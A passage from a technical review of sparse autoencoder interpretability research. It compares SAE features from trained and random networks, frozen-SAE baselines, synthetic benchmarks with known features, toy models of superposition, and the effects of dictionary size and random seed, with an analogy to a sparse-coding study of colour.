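The entropy of a feature's activity across tokens is zero if the feature responds to a single token, and grows as the activity spreads over more. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised networks it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, for example, one feature responded to "trainers", another to "papers" and a third to "Fest". A feature in a fully randomised version responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville or Tony Stark.

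High entropy alone isn't a sign of an abstract feature, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. Entropy and score together are more informative. In the randomised networks, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained network had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

Several people made a similar point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which compares the result to a well-known criticism of brain scanning. One commenter noted that single-token features are the easiest to score, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. Another said that other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the scoring procedure. This is consistent with Heap and colleagues, who say that SAEs may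 well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but object to using the average score as evidence of it.

Single-token features probably persist in the later layers because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it receives. The current token's vector therefore remains part of the sum, even if every layer adds something meaningless. A rare token also gives the activations a heavy tail in the direction of its vector. An SAE could find that direction much as sparse coding finds the red of a few flowers.

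The random networks show that the statistics of the input can produce readable features without any learned concepts. But these features respond to particular words, not to a concept that different words can express, so the networks support the colour explanation mainly for this kind of feature. This agrees with Liu and Han's results, in which the components with the heaviest tails tended to need the least context.

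### Preserving sparseness or creating it

Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why random networks might have sparse structure: the input already has it and the network preserves it, or the network creates it. The simplest case of preservation is multiplication by a random matrix. Suppose each data point is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of sparse weights, $D$ holds the true features and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a matrix $W$ gives

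$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The weights $z$ are unchanged. Only the dictionary is different, so sparse coding may still be able to recover them.

Heap and colleagues tested a random two-layer network with a nonlinear step. They generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, passed the data through the network, and trained SAEs on its inputs and on its outputs. They did the same for Gaussian data with matching mean and standard deviation. At the same reconstruction accuracy, the SAEs found much sparser codes for the sparse inputs than for the Gaussian ones, but the difference was far smaller for the outputs. Heap and colleagues conclude that the outputs of such a network are fairly sparse almost regardless of its inputs.

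Heap and colleagues repeated the test with GloVe word vectors, which represent words by the other words that tend to appear near them. The word vectors differed less from their Gaussian controls than the artificial data had. Passing either through a random network made it easier to encode sparsely. The researchers found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in a full transformer.

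A random network can create sparseness from Gaussian noise. That sparseness is neither a learned concept nor a property of text, so it fits the deflationary account better than the colour explanation. It can't fully explain the high scores, though, because descriptions refer to words, and a feature must also respond consistently to the same words to match one. The colour data were less likely to become sparse in this way, since the only nonlinear step before whitening was the cones' saturating response, which should make the tails lighter.

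### Where training makes a difference

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues had already tested a random network. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the distribution of individual weights but destroys their arrangement. The shuffled network's features had a higher median score than the trained network's on the test of predicting a feature's activity from its description, although Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which automated scores distinguished trained from random networks.

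Single-token features were again the reason. Bricken and colleagues counted a feature as single-token if the same token activated it most in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled network had more such features, and they fired more consistently on the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining features, those from the trained network scored higher. Those from the shuffled network scored about as badly as ordinary neurons, and some fired on arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or mathematical typesetting.

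Two other tests favoured the trained network. The human annotator preferred its features, partly because the scoring rubric also considered a feature's effect on the next word. In an automated version of that check, a language model read a feature's description and judged which tokens the feature should make more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network's features and 50% (chance) for the shuffled network's. The shuffled network was unlikely to beat chance because the weights that connect its features to the next word are random. These results show that the trained network uses its features, but not how those features became sparse.

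The contrast is clearer in board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small networks that predict the next move, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The networks received only lists of moves, but simple classifiers could read the positions of the pieces from their activations.

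This let the researchers list properties of the board that a good SAE should detect. For chess, the list included each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, or 768 properties such as "there is a knight on f3", plus strategic ones such as pins. They measured quality in two ways:

- Coverage takes the feature that best detects each property and averages these features' F1 scores.
- Board reconstruction finds features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses them to reconstruct the boards in another 1,000.

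Heap and colleagues report that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess network than from one with random weights. They think this differs from their own result because of the data. A word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparseness in language corresponds to concepts, but a useful chess concept needn't be rare.

The choice of measure may matter as much. A knight can stay on f3 for twenty moves, so a feature that responds only to the current token can't track it. Karvonen and colleagues also defined each property by the position on the board, whereas the description in an auto-interpretability test comes from the feature's own activity. A random network can get a high auto-interpretability score by producing features that are easy to describe, but these don't raise its score on Karvonen and colleagues' measure unless they match a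 property on their list. Applying a fixed list of concepts to random language models would help separate the effect of the data from that of the measure.

### SAEs with random vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and removed learning from parts of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary vectors that never change. Training can adjust only the encoder and the offsets.
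- The nearly frozen decoder starts from random dictionary vectors and can move each of them only a limited distance.
- The frozen encoder has random directions for computing the weights. Training can still adjust the thresholds and the dictionary vectors.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens and 73,728 features. The readability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 randomly chosen features and then predict which of 100 passages would activate each one. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

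In the main comparisons, the baselines score 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for one word with those for another. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

No single baseline achieved all three results. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the nearly frozen one, as the results for one type of SAE show:

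| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing also gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, so the SAE with a frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, and the one with a frozen encoder achieved 62%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. This is a serious problem for a test that picks the best feature for each concept.

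But "match" overstates how well the frozen SAEs did. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the researchers made 30 comparisons between fully trained and frozen SAEs on each measure. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one feature and 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

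The causal editing score also has a high floor. It averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of zero and chance-level probing results, yet it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Here and in the later layer of Gemma, the similar scores are weak evidence about random vectors, because no version did much better than an edit with no effect. In layer 12, where the trained SAE's edits did work, the frozen decoder scored far lower.

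### Which part of the SAE the score measures

The readability result seems to conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that random directions were much harder to describe than SAE features. The encoder probably explains the difference. Cunningham and colleagues used each random direction to measure activity, so nothing about that activity was learned. With a frozen decoder, training still determines which texts activate each feature. A description is scored only on those texts, so the dictionary vector could point almost anywhere without directly affecting the score.

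The frozen encoder is closer to the older test and did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Readability therefore depends mainly on what the encoder learns. This matters for the comparison with colour because Belsten and colleagues compared the dictionary vectors themselves with the unique hues, and auto-interpretability scoring involves no such comparison.

Even the frozen encoder's features reflect some learned concepts, because the underlying network is still trained. If that network gives similar activations to words about kindness, a random direction with a high threshold may happen to pick out those words. Some features of the frozen SAEs responded to broad themes, such as deadlines or people's good qualities. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

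The frozen decoder also contains some information about the data. Its best-performing version drew the vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they favoured the directions in which activations vary most but contained no information about heavy tails. This dictionary still supported fairly good probing, which is evidence against the colour explanation, at least for the dictionary vectors. The encoder could still have learned to respond along heavy-tailed directions. Measuring the kurtosis of the activations along the encoder's directions would show whether it did.

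Training frozen SAEs on random networks would combine the two kinds of control. If their features also scored well, that would show that high scores are possible without a trained network or a learned dictionary.

### How far a nearly frozen vector can move

Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its dictionary vectors were still close to their random starting points. They suspected that SAEs do well mainly through small adjustments to random vectors. To test this, they introduced the nearly frozen decoder, in which each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

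They calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying within reach of one of the 73,728 vectors is below $10^{-315}$. So the SAE almost certainly can't align a vector exactly with a feature. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, which leaves room for a partial match. A vector that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn towards it until their similarity is

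$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6.$$

That is far more than two random directions in Gemma would share, and more than the median match between Liu and Han's components and SAE vectors. So the nearly frozen SAE can learn a good deal about the directions in the data.

Tighter limits help to show how much this freedom contributes:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
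|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

All four versions started from vectors spread evenly over all directions, which is why the last row differs from the frozen decoder in the earlier table. Turning the vectors by up to 18° accounts for most of the gain in explained variance and causal editing. Such small movements are not negligible in thousands of dimensions. Probing accuracy barely changes, so high probing accuracy is weak evidence that the dictionary vectors are right.

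A random baseline can show that a test is too easy, but not which directions are correct. In a follow-up, *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model whose neurons are sparse and readable enough to serve as a reference. They compared an SAE with a transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoder's vectors had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the neurons' vectors than the SAE's did. So SAEs have room to improve in a language model too, and information about what a layer computes can help.

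### Testing features against fake copies

Another kind of control leaves both the network and the SAE alone and randomises the features' values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs, a statistical method for finding relevant variables among many candidates. For each feature, the method generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the outcome. A classifier then gets both the real features and the copies. If $\beta_j$ is the classifier's coefficient for feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the coefficient for its copy, the test statistic is

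$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score above or below its copy. The number of features that score below their copies by at least a given margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant features score above theirs by at least that margin. The method selects features that outscore their copies by at least the smallest margin that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

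Enkhbayar tested whether the 512 features with the highest average activity in an SAE for Pythia-70M helped to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The test selected 129 of the 512, and Enkhbayar concludes that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

That conclusion is too strong. A feature that detects dates accurately is unlikely to help classify the sentiment of a film review, so the test would reject it. The test also misses relevant features whose effect is too small to detect. It measures relevance to one task, not whether a feature matches a concept or whether the network uses it.

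The guarantee about false discoveries also requires the copies to have the same joint distribution as the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian approximation, although SAE features are never negative and usually have heavy tails. Choosing features by average activity favoured frequently active ones (the top-ranked feature was active on 74% of the sentences), so the test largely leaves out the rare features for which the colour explanation is most plausible.

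### The equivalent controls for colour

In the colour study, the closest equivalents to random dictionaries are the rotated and rival sets of colours, none of which reached as low a value of the sparse coding objective as the learned set. Trained SAEs similarly explained more variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, so learning found a more efficient dictionary in both cases. The results for random SAEs call into question the inference that an efficient dictionary corresponds to human concepts, which the colour controls didn't test.

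The rotated colours are also a more specific control than random vectors, because rotation preserves the angles between the six vectors and changes only where the set points. Researchers could do the same with an SAE by rotating all its dictionary vectors together and retraining the encoder. If the rotated dictionary explained much less variance but its features were just as easy to describe, that would be strong evidence that readability doesn't depend on where the dictionary vectors point.

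## Tests on data whose features are known

Researchers can test an SAE on artificial activations, which they build by adding up directions they chose themselves. These directions are the true features of the data, so a good SAE should find them. Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary this way on a language model's activations, because nobody has a list of the model's correct features.

In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture tested SAEs on data with two true features per dimension. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. The researchers matched each true feature to the dictionary vector with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities over all the features. The SAE recovered nearly all the features even when its dictionary was up to eight times too large, although larger dictionaries needed a stronger sparsity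 penalty. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data accurately but used the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that the dictionary is correct.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov and colleagues, whose frozen SAEs did almost as well as trained ones on several tests, also ran a much harder version of this experiment. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them, with strengths mostly close to 1. Their SAEs had 3,200 dictionary vectors and used about 20 at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

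The tests compared four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the 20 largest values for each data point. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some data points can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the data by itself.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 to any dictionary vector. Those three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, which Korznikov and colleagues say would normally count as fairly good.

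Some features in language models are far more common than others. The researchers therefore repeated the test with features whose frequencies ranged from about one data point in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, while the explained variance was about 71%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE can leave out a feature that is active once in 300,000 data points with almost no increase in its average error.

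Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this explanation. They also suggest the advantage is an artefact of the simple data, because frozen versions of TopK did about as well as the trained version on real activations. This evidence is weak because their own results suggest those evaluations can't reliably distinguish correct directions from random ones. TopK may have recovered more of the language model's features without scoring higher.

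### How crowding hides heavy tails

The colour dictionary is far less crowded, with two vectors per dimension instead of 32. Only eight sets of three colours can be active together, whereas there are about $5 \times 10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 features out of 3,200.

Crowding also hides the heavy tails that the colour explanation depends on. Let $p$ be the share of data points in which a feature is active, and suppose that every active feature has a strength of 1. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.1, so the variance along the feature's own direction is roughly

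$$p + \frac{20}{100}.$$

The first term comes from the feature itself and the second from its overlaps with the other active features. When all features are equally common, $p$ is 0.00625, so the feature accounts for only 3% of the variance in its own direction. The excess kurtosis in that direction is about 0.3, compared with about 0.15 in a random direction. Natural colours have an excess kurtosis of 27 along L−M, and the median for the activation components that Liu and Han sampled is about 20.

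These artificial data therefore lack the strongly heavy-tailed directions that the colour explanation requires. Three SAE designs failed on the data, but this is weak evidence about what SAEs do when such directions exist.

The same calculation may partly explain why the SAEs recovered mainly common features. When feature frequencies vary, the excess kurtosis is about 0.65 along the direction of the most common feature, but along the directions of the rarest features it is no higher than along a random direction. A rare feature's own weight has an extremely heavy tail, but interference from other features masks it.

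### More realistic artificial data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. They arranged most of the features in trees, so that a feature for golden retrievers, for example, can be active only when the feature for dogs is. Features that share a parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", cannot be active together. They gave the SAEs 4,096 dictionary vectors, fewer than the number of true features, because they expect the same to be true for language models.

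None of the five SAE designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested fully recovered the features. The best was Matryoshka, whose units detected their matching true features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974, so the information was in the activations. They point out that SAEs fall short even when every concept is a single direction in the model, although researchers sometimes blame SAE failures on concepts that aren't.

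When the researchers made the strength of each feature vary more, the dictionary vectors of every SAE design matched the true features better. The standard SAE, which penalises the sum of the weights as the colour study did, then gave the best match. More variable strengths give heavier tails, so the colour explanation predicts this result, although the researchers didn't measure the tails. But the SAEs became worse at detecting when a feature was active, because weak activity was hard to distinguish from interference.

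Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the same artificial data. With 20 features active at a time, they got these results:

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity of true features to their closest vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the designs that explained more variance also recovered the features better, so explained variance has some use in comparing SAEs of equal sparsity. Matryoshka came last, but had come first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two teams used different training settings and measured recovery differently, so a ranking of designs can depend on these choices even when the data are the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these data to test the benchmarks themselves, with an ideal SAE built from the true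 features as a reference.

All these tests assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, which may not hold for every concept in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so researchers must guess both. Real activations may also have properties that nobody has thought to include in the tests.

The data used by Korznikov and colleagues may already be harder than real activations, although they argue that more realistic data would only be harder, which would make failure on simple data more serious. Their data has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so a typical feature has a similarity of about 0.35 to its closest neighbour. In the data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, that similarity is about 0.15, and they estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need about a billion features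 to reach even this level.

### Why networks store features in opposite directions

In the tests so far, the researchers chose the directions at random. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead let small networks learn the directions. Each network compressed a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then estimated $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$.

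One network had to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important ones in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

An antipodal pair works because the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose the network stores two features as one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. It can read the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is active, both readings are correct. If both are active, with values 0.8 and 0.5, $h$ is 0.3 and the network reads them as 0.3 and 0. Such errors are rare when features are sparse, since two independent features that are each absent 95% of the time are both active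 in only 0.25% of cases.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that captures this. For two dictionary vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$ with weights $z_i$ and $z_j$, they define the effective interference as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. An antipodal pair has an inner product of −1, the most negative value possible for vectors of length 1. But if the two features are never active together, their effective interference is zero.

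Independent features can form antipodal pairs simply because they are rare. When Elhage and colleagues used features that never occurred together, the networks put them in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together ended up in perpendicular directions or, when there were too few dimensions for that, side by side.

In the colour data, red and green are opposites because they lie at the two ends of the L−M axis, and a single colour can't lie towards both. Sparse coding then gives the two ends separate units that are not active together. In the toy networks, features get opposite directions because they rarely occur together. Such features could be unrelated, like Arabic script and tax law, so an antipodal pair in a language model is no evidence that the model treats the two concepts as opposites.

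Elhage and colleagues compare their networks' solutions to the way repelling electric charges spread out over a sphere. Six charges form three antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes, roughly like the six colours. This is another reason to think the colour pairs may not need heavy tails. However, the researchers warn that it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

### The ring of months

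Words in real text have more complicated correlations than the features in these toy networks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies how such correlations affect the arrangement of features. It starts with twelve artificial features that behave like the months of the year, each tending to occur with its neighbours.

On the same data, networks with fewer than six dimensions for these features arranged them in a ring, those with six to ten used antipodal pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own dimension.

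Prieto and colleagues then divided text from Wikipedia into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words, excluding words such as prepositions, appeared in each block. Each word was a true feature, and the network compressed the 10,000 features into 1,000 numbers.

The network's vectors for the months formed a ring when the researchers plotted them along their two main axes. Neighbouring months appear in the same block more often than distant ones. January, for example, appears with February or December more often than with August. Principal components analysis of the word counts for the months gave the same ring without a network. The vectors for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words tend to appear with.

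Overlap between these vectors is often useful, because a block that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. In 81% of the held-out blocks that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from the whole block than from the word alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed most of the false signal. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the months, even though none of their vectors were perpendicular.

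As the number of dimensions in the network increased, the ring of months disappeared before the ordered arrangement of Roman numerals did. With a second collection of web text, the days of the week formed a similar ring.

These results support the view that meaningful structure can already be in the text, but not the colour explanation in particular. The ring comes from correlations, which is why principal components analysis can find it. The six colours come from the shape of the distribution after whitening has removed the correlations. Text with the same correlations but no heavy tails would still give a ring of months. However, the ring is an arrangement of features that the researchers had already defined as words, so the experiment doesn't show that correlations alone would lead an SAE to find readable features.

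A ring can also come from the computation a network performs rather than from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 113, with each number equally likely to be paired with any number. The network still arranged the numbers in a circle, because it represented their sines and cosines to do the addition. A ring in a trained language model could come from either source.

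### Matching a feature without detecting it

The recovery scores above compare dictionary vectors with true features, but they don't always measure whether the corresponding unit is active when the feature is present. Bal, an independent researcher, tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) on a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues. The network had 32 features and 8 dimensions. After training, it represented 22 features well and had dropped the 10 least important.

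Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 dictionary vectors on the network's activations. For each of the 22 features, a good SAE, with 4 units active at a time, had a vector with a similarity of at least 0.9. A deliberately poor SAE, with 13 active units, had such a match for only about a tenth of the features. For each feature, Bal took the closest vector, ignoring its sign, and presented 500 inputs in which only that feature was active.

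The units for 2 of the 22 closest vectors never fired in the good SAE, compared with 17 of 22 in the poor SAE. Bal attributes most of these 17 failures to competition from units with larger values, which filled all 13 places. The abstract says all 17 features had passed the 0.9 standard, but only one had. The result for the poor SAE is therefore mostly that units with poorly matching vectors never fired, which is much less surprising than if the vectors had matched well.

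Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over the order of the computer's arithmetic. The good SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22. The poor SAE's results changed a great deal, and it now matched 18 features, 3 of which never activated the matched unit.

The two inert matches in the good SAE had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, and antipodal pairs explain both matches. For example, the toy network had stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and one dictionary vector lay along their common line. Its unit fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, because the SAE doesn't allow negative values. When Bal forced the unit to take a negative value, feature 8 appeared in the network's output with little effect on other features. The vector could therefore steer feature 8, even though its unit couldn't detect it.

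This problem arises only if matching ignores the sign. Such matching could also count a colour dictionary with a vector for red but none for green as having found green. An SAE with non-negative weights normally needs another vector, or a combination of several, to reconstruct feature 8, so matching that included the sign might find a unit that does fire. A single unit could also represent both ends of an axis if its weight could be negative, as in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

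Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts, each with eight handwritten positive examples and eight negative ones. Since the true directions were unknown, Bal estimated them from the difference between the two sets and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match that met this threshold, and one of the seven matched units never fired for its concept. A single dictionary vector was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Errors in the estimated directions may partly explain these results, and seven matches are too few to estimate how common inert features are in real SAEs.

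## Changing the size, seed and sign of a dictionary

Training an SAE requires choosing the number of vectors in the dictionary, the random seed, and whether weights can be negative. These choices would matter little if the activations fully determined the features. Researchers have varied all three on real activations, and the features changed each time, though never completely.

### Larger dictionaries

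When Belsten and colleagues enlarged the colour dictionary from four vectors to eight, most of the earlier vectors stayed, and new ones divided regions that a single vector had covered. SAEs do something similar, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

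In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares SAEs of different sizes by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method it calls stitching. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had a version of the feature, and the stitched SAE represents the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the paper classifies features by cosine similarity.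 For GPT-2, it counts a feature as new if its similarity to every vector in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was higher than the larger one's by 0.77 where this feature was active and by 0.48 elsewhere. Adding the new features to the smaller SAE and then swapping its original features for their counterparts turned it into the larger one, and on average the error fell in both stages.

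The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. In colour, by contrast, even four vectors can reach every point of the space, and extra vectors mainly shorten the codes.

Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution because it has one active weight instead of two. Similarly, the seven-vector colour dictionary has a vector for brown, which the six-vector dictionary can describe as black with some red and yellow.

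To test whether such combinations are common, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 vectors of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each original vector. The vector for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

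The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the original vectors. Four vectors picked from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the original vectors do share parts. But the other 45% could include information specific to Einstein that isn't captured by any sum of general concepts. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with the closest vectors from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Coarse features therefore partly remain in larger dictionaries as components of finer ones.

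The six-vector colour dictionary stands out because it matches the unique hues and forms three pairs of opposites. Leask and colleagues found no comparable size for SAEs, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, so they can't rule out a special size in other models or larger SAEs. Judging features by their readability is unlikely to reveal one, since people recognise both broad concepts such as "scientist" and narrow ones such as "Einstein".

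### New random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

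Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so even 30% is far more than chance would produce. The activations strongly constrain the dictionary but don't determine it. The matching method seems to matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that pairing features one to one and taking the nearest vector gave almost identical sets of matches.

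Many of the unshared features were readable. Features that recurred in more SAEs had higher auto-interpretability scores on average. But one feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 even though its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses readable features that another run would find. This is a problem for the colour explanation, because the shape of the data alone can't explain why a feature that depends on the random start is readable.

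ReLU SAEs, which penalise the sum of the weights, shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 in which over 90% of features were shared. The colour study used the same kind of penalty, so ReLU SAEs are the closest match to it, and the 30% figure probably makes the comparison look worse than it should. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it.

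The effect of frequency is less clear. The most frequently active features tended to recur in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, as one would expect if each SAE had room for only some of the rare features and the selection varied between runs. But many unshared features were active more often than the average shared one, so rarity can't fully explain why some features aren't shared.

Two runs could also find different vectors that span the same subspace, as the title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests. Whitened Gaussian colours would behave this way, since they have no preferred hues. If this is common in SAEs, the unstable features probably lack the distinct heavy tails that fix the colour directions. Comparing the kurtosis of stable and unstable features would test this. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already has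 a suitable way to sort them. It counts a feature as stable only if it has a match in every other run, and as unstable only if it has a match in none.

A match between vectors doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched features has the same effect on a model's output. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its published Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may partly explain any similarity between their features.

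### What the five image collections test

Belsten and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary to each of their five image collections, and the general pattern of six colours recurred. This is compatible with the SAE result, because Paulo and Belrose kept the data the same and changed the random start, while Belsten and colleagues changed the data. The agreement between the five fits shows that scenes from several countries have a similar colour distribution. It also makes a lucky start an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but it doesn't show how often a new start on the same images would lead to a different dictionary.

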